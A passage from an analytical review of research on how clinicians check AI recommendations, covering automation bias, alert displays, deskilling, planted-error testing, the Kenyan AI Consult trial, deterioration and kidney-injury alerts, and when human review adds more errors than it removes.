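Other evidence supports this explanation. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

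A trial could separate the two explanations by giving one group of doctors no advice and the others identical text, credited either to an AI or to a colleague. The scores would then give two effects:

Effect of false information = score without advice − score with wrong advice from a "colleague"

Extra effect of automation = score with wrong advice from a "colleague" − score with the same advice from an "AI"

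If the scores were 75% without advice, 65% with a colleague's wrong advice and 60% with the AI's, the false information would account for 10 points of the drop and the AI label for five. The trial would also need groups that received correct advice under each label. If the AI label increased acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount, doctors would trust AI more without being worse at telling good advice from bad. The researchers should also record what the doctors looked up, because automation bias is a failure to check, and two groups can get the same score even if one checked much less.

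Much of the loss probably has nothing to do with AI as such. The result is still worrying for a hospital, since a wrong dose does the same harm whatever its source, and software can repeat an error across thousands of patients. But if doctors are vulnerable to any plausible falsehood, a screen that makes the facts easy to check will help more than a general warning about AI.

Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot from the notes of those who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, which the researchers consider compelling evidence that physicians weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments directly. This is reassuring, but the comparison can't show what the physicians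 would have done with a wrong assessment, because a doctor who copies a correct one may write much the same note as a doctor who reaches it alone.

### Accuracy cues and traffic lights

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the Pakistani group next tested a change to what doctors see on the screen (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time the advice contained errors in three cases for every physician. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

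According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the color of the light. The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy is 80%, ratings of 90%, 70% and 65% have a mean of 75%, so the light is red.

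Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a worthwhile gain from a small change to the screen, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much. Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything. We also can't subtract the gain from the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, because that trial used a different model and comparison.

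The lights can only help if the three models detect the error. They may detect a mistake that someone has inserted into otherwise sound advice more easily than one they would all make. For instance, if a specialist's advice by phone never reached the notes, all three could assign high confidence to a plan that ignores it. A green light would then make the doctor less likely to question the plan. Before adopting such lights, a hospital should collect real errors from its own software and count how many get a green light. It could also consider withholding advice that gets a red light, since it is odd to show a doctor a recommendation and tell her to doubt it.

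### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears.

In a study of skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters if users see the AI's answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the study involved nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. Physicians generally stayed accurate when the AI was wrong, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But physicians who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more, particularly if it came with an explanation written by a language model. Zewe's MIT article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance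 vary based on user expertise*, suggests that users should give a hypothesis first and the AI should then point out other conditions to consider.

A second trial suggests the opposite. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomised 70 American physicians to see a customised version of GPT-4's analysis of a written case either before or after working through the case themselves. The software could then set out where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps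 (interval 1.1 to 16).

The two results are compatible, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors and their AI was good, with an average score of 87% by itself. Deferring to a good adviser raises a doctor's score, while deferring to a bad one lowers it. Showing the AI's answer first therefore improves the average score if:

share of advice that is right × gain when it is right > share that is wrong × loss when it is wrong

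If 90% of the advice is right, a gain of one point on those cases offsets a loss of up to nine points on the rest. But an average score counts all points equally, and a slightly better list of tests for nine patients does not make up for a missed case of meningitis in the tenth. The case for having clinicians decide before they see the advice is therefore strongest where a mistake could be fatal or the software is often wrong.

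Good advice can also mislead some clinicians. In the group that saw the AI second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12 (8%).

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctor's diagnoses, even though they had instructed it to disregard what the doctor had written. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given the doctor's answer, compared with 3% when it was not. A second opinion that repeats the first will make a mistaken doctor more confident, so the software should produce its answer without access to the doctor's and only then compare the two.

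Participants who followed the instructions took a mean of 723 seconds per case when they decided first, and 631 seconds when they saw the AI's recommendation first. At that rate, 20 decisions on a ward would take about half an hour longer. Six of the 43 doctors assigned to decide first did not always follow the procedure, even with a researcher present. A hurried doctor could also satisfy the requirement by typing anything.

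The method is also a poor fit for prepared orders and drafted summaries, which save time because the doctor doesn't have to write them. A hospital could limit it to the most important detail. For example, a doctor might have to enter the dose she intends before the software reveals the one in its draft, and the screen would then show any mismatch. Neither study tested this limited version of the method.

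### When explanations mislead

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that explanations can help physicians understand and verify the reasons for a diagnosis. A doctor who knows why the software suspects pneumonia can check that reason against the same X-ray and disagree.

Xu's study compared four displays: a prediction with a confidence level, a prediction with similar images, a heat map of the important parts of the image, and a plain-language explanation. According to Zewe, clinicians did best with the prediction alone, and the plain-language explanation improved their accuracy least. Columbia DBMI reports that accuracy among people without medical training rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Zewe adds that these users found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

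The comparison between the two groups isn't entirely fair, because the public had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had to list possible skin diseases. Still, Xu's account of the difference makes sense. An experienced doctor can test an explanation against what she knows, but someone with less knowledge may have little else to go on. That is a concern in hospitals, where junior doctors do much of the ordering and even senior ones work outside their specialty at night.

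An explanation may also have little to do with how the software reached its answer. Sánchez notes that many methods compute an approximate explanation after the prediction, that small changes in the input can alter that explanation, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

In the apixaban example, the software might display an explanation that 5 mg twice a day is the standard dose for preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. This is true and could persuade a tired doctor to sign. A note reading "Dose copied from a prescription two years ago; current weight 58 kg" would be far more useful, because it gives the source of the number and the patient's current weight, which makes the dose wrong. Sánchez similarly favours identified sources and explicit uncertainty over persuasive rationales.

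### Loss of skill after using AI

All these remedies depend on clinicians being able to recognise the error without help. If using AI weakens that ability, their check on its recommendations will get worse over time, even if nobody changes the software.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while staff were getting used to the tool. Each of the 19 endoscopists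 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and focused without it.

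However, the doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

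A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which after adjustment was no different from their starting rate.

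Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be a habit of waiting for the software, which fades once doctors stop using it. But the Norwegian trial also used a different AI and a different measure, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its staff to cope when the system goes down. On the present evidence, hospitals have reason to keep testing clinicians without AI, but not yet to withhold a tool that helps them. Neither study covers the skill of reviewing a drafted note or order.

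### How a hospital can test its own reviewers

AHRQ warns that human review assumes consistent, effective reviewers, which "does not always hold true". A hospital can test this assumption on its own wards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats error detection as one of the aims of human oversight. Whether it works depends on whether the error is detectable and whether the person can identify it and act on it.

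Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether clinicians catch them. The safety team takes a correct draft order, changes the dose and puts it in a doctor's normal queue. Whatever she decides, the system holds the order before it can reach the pharmacy, tells her that it was a test and returns the correct draft. The hold has to be automatic because a person assigned to stop the order could miss it too. A hospital that can't guarantee this should use invented patients in a test copy of the record. Urgent orders are unsuitable because the test delays them.

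Suppose that doctors catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval is:

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 60% ± 13.6 percentage points

The true rate at which doctors catch errors could therefore plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. If one real draft in 100 has a serious error, doctors would miss about three to five of the 10 errors in 1,000 drafts.

Fifty errors are enough to show that review is far from perfect, but not to compare wards. If another ward caught 36 of 50 (72%), the interval for the 12-point difference would run from about −6 to 30 points, so the two wards might be equally good at catching errors. Narrowing the margin of error for one ward to five points would take about 370 planted errors. The formula is valid only if the results are independent. If only five doctors reviewed all 50 drafts, one careless doctor could account for many of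 the misses, and the real uncertainty would be greater.

The planted errors should resemble mistakes the software has made, in type and difficulty. The hospital also has to count how often doctors reject correct drafts, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Staff should know the tests exist, and a miss shouldn't count against them. Regular tests may make reviewers more alert, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the testing continues.

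The 20 misses are worth sorting by cause, using Gaube and colleagues' conditions. If the patient's weight wasn't on the screen, the hospital needs a screen that shows it. If doctors saw the weight but didn't know it mattered, they need training or a pharmacist's help. If they noticed the problem but found the order too awkward to change, more vigilance won't help.

Time per review is easy to collect because the record system can log it. It is more informative when some drafts contain planted errors. If doctors spent a median of 40 seconds on the drafts whose errors they caught and eight seconds on those whose errors they missed, short reviews would be a useful warning sign. If the times were the same, telling people to slow down would probably achieve little.

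Sánchez proposes testing override rates as a safety indicator, but the rate by itself can hide a great deal. In this invented example, reviewers have gone back over 200 recommendations on each of two wards and found that 20 were wrong:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 18 of 180 (10%) | 28 of 180 (16%) |

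Clinicians on both wards override 15% of recommendations, but those on Ward A catch six times as many wrong ones. Ward B's clinicians reject more correct recommendations, which can also harm patients.

Outcomes help establish which recommendations were wrong, but they can mislead. A patient who stays well after treatment for suspected sepsis may have recovered because of the antibiotics or may never have had sepsis. Reviewers who don't know whether the clinician accepted the recommendation should therefore judge it by what staff could have known at the time. They can then use the outcomes to choose which cases to review again.

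Incident reports can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. AHRQ advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their reporting systems, give staff a clear way to flag worrying outputs, and compare a tool's real performance with the vendor's figures. Without an AI category, staff may record a wrong dose that began in an AI draft as an ordinary prescribing error. But somebody has to notice a problem and take the time to report it, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of errors. If doctors on a ward catch 60% of planted errors and never report a real one, they are probably correcting some real errors without telling anyone and missing others.

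## Whether clinicians follow a right recommendation, and whether patients benefit

A doctor who rejects every recommendation will never sign for a wrong dose, but then the software does nothing for her patients. Correct advice helps only if it leads someone to do something they wouldn't have done anyway, and only if that changes how the patient fares:

Patients helped = patients correctly flagged × extra share who get the right treatment because of the alert × share of those who do better for it

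Suppose a tool correctly flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would have received the right treatment without it. If the alert raises that number to 70, and the treatment helps one in five patients who receive it, two patients benefit from the alert. Accuracy studies measure only how many patients the tool flags correctly.

### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

The most detailed evidence on what clinicians do with a language model's advice comes from primary care clinics in Kenya, not hospitals. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private network, runs in and around Nairobi. The staff in the trial were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask.

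As the officer fills in the record, GPT-4o reads it in the background and returns a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical concern. In an almost identical version that Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied earlier (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025), clinicians could ignore a yellow signal but had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

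Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in judged the events.

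Treatment failed slightly more often with the AI tool (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a figure below 1 favours the tool.

Both can be correct if some clinics have sicker patients than others. In this invented example, 1,000 patients see a clinician without AI and 1,000 see one with it:

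| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 800 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 8 of 200 (4%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Both clinics | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients went to the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

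Something similar probably happened in Kenya. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. When the researchers estimated the effect for each clinic, 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but its interval includes no effect and slight harm. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds. The AI group had more failures in absolute terms, which a reader could easily miss.

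Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so a smaller benefit would not have shown up clearly. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, but with 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the other, the trial provides little evidence about rare harms.

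### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The family physicians considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

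Clinicians rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, but the reviewers counted 716 unjustified decisions, so an override rate would have missed most of them. Even if every rejection and every case of full compliance was unjustified, clinicians must have followed only part of the advice in at least 289 of the 716. The true number is probably higher, because the advice was mostly good and following all of it can rarely have been a mistake. A clinician who followed only part of an alert might, for instance, stop an unnecessary antibiotic but skip the recommended blood test.

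The reviewers may have been too harsh. They relied on clinicians' notes, and clinicians don't always record that a patient refused a test or couldn't pay for it. Some alerts may also have been about incomplete records more than treatment, because Penda had set the earlier version to show red when vital signs were missing. Still, unwritten reasons are unlikely to explain seven cases in ten.

Advice can also be right without being worth a busy clinician's time. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, told Michigan Public that its recommendations help her about half the time, and that the rest are less useful but seldom wrong. She said her team may see five or six patients an hour. At that pace, a clinician who gets three sensible suggestions may reasonably act on only the most urgent one.

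### Fewer errors, but no clear gain for patients

The earlier study of AI Consult looks much more favourable. Korom and colleagues compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, 39,849 in all, at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

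Most errors that a reviewer can find in the notes evidently do no visible harm within two weeks, often because the patient would have recovered whatever the clinician did. This helps explain the gap between errors and outcomes. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. If that is a 13% reduction, the reviewers must have found treatment errors in about 55% of the visits without AI, yet treatment failed in only about 2% of patients in the later trial.

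Suppose errors cause half of the 20 failures among 1,000 patients. Removing 13% of the errors would prevent 1.3 failures. A trial of 9,691 patients could not detect a difference that small, even though reviewers might notice the better notes straight away.

Better notes also don't necessarily mean better care. In the randomised trial, reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. But clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever in that group and 79% in the other, and the researchers found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure. During the earlier study, the share of AI-group visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were improving, but some may have learned what to type to avoid a red alert.

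An accurate diagnosis helps patients only if clinicians take the next step. Staff in the randomised trial classed about half of the relevant patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes but tested only 5% to 6% of those, with or without the tool.

Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri says a yellow alert prompted her to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect that may need surgery. A phone call two weeks later would have captured little of the benefit of that diagnosis.

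Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might have a larger effect at clinics without them. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group. A clinic could reasonably use the tool for that saving and for the better notes, as long as nobody claims it has been proven to make patients healthier.

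### Hospital warnings that went with fewer deaths

Deaths are more common in hospitals than in primary care, so a hospital trial needs fewer patients to detect an effect on deaths. In the most striking result, the death rate was 0.55% with CONCERN, a warning score based on nurses' documentation, and 0.95% without it. The model looks for signs that a nurse is already worried (Rossetti, 2025, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*). For example, a nurse might check a patient's vital signs every two hours on a ward that requires it every six, or withhold a drug that slows the heart because the patient's pulse is lower than usual. Every hour, the software turns such patterns into a green, yellow or red score, which appears in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in.

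*AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that across two health systems, the risk of death was 35.6% lower and stays were 11.2% shorter with the score. Patients on units with the score were also about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

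That is a very large effect for a colored icon. The trial randomized 74 units rather than individual patients, which makes chance differences between the groups more likely. The researchers planned to use data from the six months before the trial, which would have shown whether the units already differed, but they dropped that analysis because so many patients moved between units. Movement between the two kinds of unit would normally make a real benefit look smaller, so it is unlikely to have created the result. The effect is probably real, but another hospital might not see one as large.

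At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, a machine learning model generated alerts on four units, but the software sent them to clinicians on only some of those units. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* (2024) describes the comparison, which covered 2,740 patients. The alerts went to the patient's nurses and doctors or to a rapid response team of intensive care physicians. Patients whose alerts were sent were 43% more likely to have their care escalated, more likely to get drugs that support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days. This evidence is weaker than CONCERN's, since the researchers did not randomise patients and stopped the study early because of COVID-19.

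Escalations rose and deaths fell in both the CONCERN and Mount Sinai studies, although both teams had expected fewer escalations. The CONCERN protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists fewer unanticipated transfers to intensive care among its aims, and the abstract of Mount Sinai's *Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* (2024) gives fewer escalations as the hypothesis. The most likely explanation is that patients benefited from being moved sooner. Stanford's evaluation counted fewer escalations as a success, so by that measure a rise in escalations could look like a failure even if it helped patients.

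More transfers to intensive care require more beds, and Peter Liu, commenting on CONCERN for JournalFeed, thinks hospitals should increase their intensive care capacity before they adopt such a system. An editorial on the Mount Sinai study, *Moving from in silico to in clinico evaluations*, points out that alerts direct resources towards some patients and away from others. Mount Sinai has since limited this problem on its stepdown units, which provide a level of care between intensive care and an ordinary ward, by having a team of intensive care physicians visit the 15 patients with the highest scores every day. Choosing a fixed number of patients sets the workload in advance, whereas a threshold can produce five alerts one day and 50 the next.

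Two other studies report fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) is a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients, in which software read heart tracings and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. In the group with warnings, 3.6% died within 90 days, significantly fewer than in the comparison group. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that sent alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index to rapid response teams. Mortality was 23.1% before the system and 18.6% after it, and the adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of other changes at those hospitals, but it suggests that a mediocre score may be good enough if the right people receive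 it.

Other trials found no benefit to patients. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of such tools, describes a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The nurse manager received real-time alerts about patients at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care, but neither outcome changed.

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients, five testing AI and five testing other decision support. Ten is a small number given how much software is in use. Eight reported an improvement in at least one measure of care, such as how closely staff followed a protocol, but only two reported lower mortality, one testing a sepsis model and the other an early-warning system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*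 (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider research on how people and AI work together, but it is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied and isn't designed to estimate effects on patients.

### A kidney alert that may have done harm

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that staff often miss. The alert used a fixed rule, not AI, and appeared when a patient's creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear, had risen by a set amount. All but 11 of the 6,030 patients in the trial had the condition, so the trial is a good test of the effect of correct information alone.

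At six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, an alert box appeared for half of the patients whenever a clinician who could write orders opened their chart. The box offered to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of orders for tests and scans, but it gave no advice specific to the patient. For the other half, the software recorded an alert without showing it to anyone.

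Clinicians responded a little to the alert. They documented the injury in 70.0% of patients with the alert and 63.0% without it, and ordered a fluid drip within a day for 38.4% with it and 34.8% without it. But the injury got worse, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% without it.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients with the alert died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 without it (8.6%). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 58% higher with the alert (95% confidence interval 8% to 131%).

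Chance could still explain the extra deaths with the alert at the two non-teaching hospitals. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died in each group, so the four teaching hospitals had somewhat fewer deaths with the alert (213 against 232). If the alert had no effect, we would expect differences in both directions. Wilson and colleagues had planned to examine each hospital separately, but they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. However, they calculate that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of such patients at the two non-teaching hospitals had died, the same as in the group without alerts, so the alert group's death rate was the unusual one.

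Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause of the deaths, but extra fluids, changes in medication, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain them. They suggest that alerts may distract staff from more important problems, or push them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued. Larger teaching hospitals may also have safeguards against mistakes such as wrong doses. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis to test, which seems right, but it is still a reason not to assume that an accurate alert is harmless.

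*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury, more dialysis and more visits from kidney specialists, but not with lower mortality.

### A clear response, spare staff and time to act

The programs associated with fewer deaths may have worked because staff knew what to do about a flagged patient, someone was free to do it, and the warning came early enough to help. Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor fits this explanation best, since it has remote nurses, a set procedure, and rapid response nurses who have no patients of their own. Mount Sinai and RWJBarnabas also sent alerts to teams whose job is to respond. By contrast, Wilson's alert went to busy clinicians and concerned a condition with no standard cure, and Bailey's went to a manager.

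To improve kidney injury alerts, Wilson's team first made them more specific, showing them only for patients taking one of three types of drug that can harm the kidneys. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023), clinicians stopped such a drug within a day for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% of those without it. Slightly fewer patients did badly with the alert, but the difference could be due to chance.

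*Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) tested recommendations written by human experts. Within an hour of a kidney alert, a physician and a pharmacist wrote personal recommendations for each of 4,003 patients, and the researchers delivered them to clinicians for a random half. Clinicians carried out 33.8% of the delivered recommendations and 24.3% of the undelivered ones, because they had reached the same decisions themselves. Delivering the recommendations therefore raised the rate by 9.5 percentage points, and a hospital that counted only the 33.8% would have overstated the experts' effect more than threefold. Patients whose clinicians received the recommendations did no better than the others.

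In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) went further by acting before kidney injury developed. A machine learning score identified 180 at-risk patients at the University of Chicago. For half of them, a kidney specialist visited and spoke to the patient's team within six hours. Even with a clear response, extra staff and time to act, the early visits did not lower the rate of kidney injury. It developed in 42% of the patients who had early visits and 36% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

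Part of the reason may be that the extra specialist only gave advice, which the patient's usual team still had to carry out. The team fully followed 41% of the specialists' recommendations about drugs and fluids in the early-visit group, compared with 68% in the usual-care group, where specialists came only after a problem had appeared. The 68% is based on only 22 recommendations. Doctors may take advice more seriously once the patient is visibly ill, or when they have asked for it.

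Churpek and colleagues contrast their result with a successful trial by Zarbock and colleagues, which had no AI. It used a urine test to find 1,180 surgical patients at risk, and half of them were due to get a set package of preventive care. Putting the four larger kidney trials together shows how much more that one changed what staff did:

| What staff received | Action measured | With it | Without it | Bad outcome with it | Bad outcome without it |
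|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General alert | Fluid drip ordered | 38.4% | 34.8% | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Alert about specific drugs | Drug stopped | 61.1% | 55.9% | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| Advice from a kidney team | Recommendation carried out | 33.8% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 18.4% |
| Preventive care package | Package followed | 47% | 5% | 14.4% | 22.3% |

A bad outcome means worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death in the first three trials, and moderate or severe kidney injury in the last. The patients and the actions differ too, so the table is suggestive at most. But the only intervention with a clear benefit changed care for about four patients in ten, while the others changed it for one in ten or fewer.

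Patients therefore benefit only if staff do something they would not have done anyway and the treatment works, even when there is a clear response, spare staff and early warning. Some tools succeed without a formal response. Rossetti's description of CONCERN covers the display and staff training but no set procedure for a red score, and the tool in the heart-tracing trial only warned physicians. Both tools warned about patients who might die soon, and a hospital can help such patients in many ways, including moving them to intensive care. Doctors have fewer good options when they learn that a patient's kidneys are failing.

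Hospitals can measure the part of this that depends on their own staff. Wilson and colleagues had the record system itself choose at random which patients' alerts to show, and a hospital could do the same with a new tool, subject to ethical review:

Extra action = share treated when staff see the alert − share treated when they don't

A trial would need about 350 flagged patients in each group to detect a rise from 24% to 34%, as in Aklilu's trial, if each patient had one recommendation. It would need about 15,000 in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 8.9% to 8.0%. A single hospital can therefore learn within months whether an alert changes treatment, but it will usually need larger trials to learn whether that treatment saves lives.

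## When software may act without a clinician's approval

Clinicians miss some wrong recommendations and reject some right ones, so reviewing an AI's output can add errors as well as remove them. If review adds more errors than it removes on a particular task, patients may be better off when the software does that task alone.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Let w be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and d the share of right recommendations that reviewers turn into a wrong action. Without review, the error rate is w. With review, some errors slip through and reviewers introduce others:

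Errors after review = w(1 − c) + (1 − w)d

Review therefore beats the AI alone only if:

wc > (1 − w)d

Suppose w is 8%, c is 40% and d is 5%. Of 1,000 recommendations, 80 are wrong, and reviewers correct 32 of them. They also spoil 46 of the 920 right ones. That leaves 94 errors (9.4%), compared with 80 (8%) if nobody had reviewed anything. A catch rate of 40% isn't unduly pessimistic, given that doctors in one simulation missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages. More careful reviewers reverse the result:

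| Share of errors caught | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48 | 46 | 94 |
| 57.5% | 34 | 46 | 80 |
| 80% | 16 | 46 | 62 |

As the AI improves, review becomes harder to justify. Suppose the AI's error rate (w) falls to 4% and reviewers still overrule 5% of its correct recommendations (d). In 1,000 cases, even reviewers who catch all 40 of the AI's errors do more harm than good, because they introduce 48 of their own. In practice d would probably fall too, since people overrule software less often when it is nearly always right, but they would also check it less carefully.

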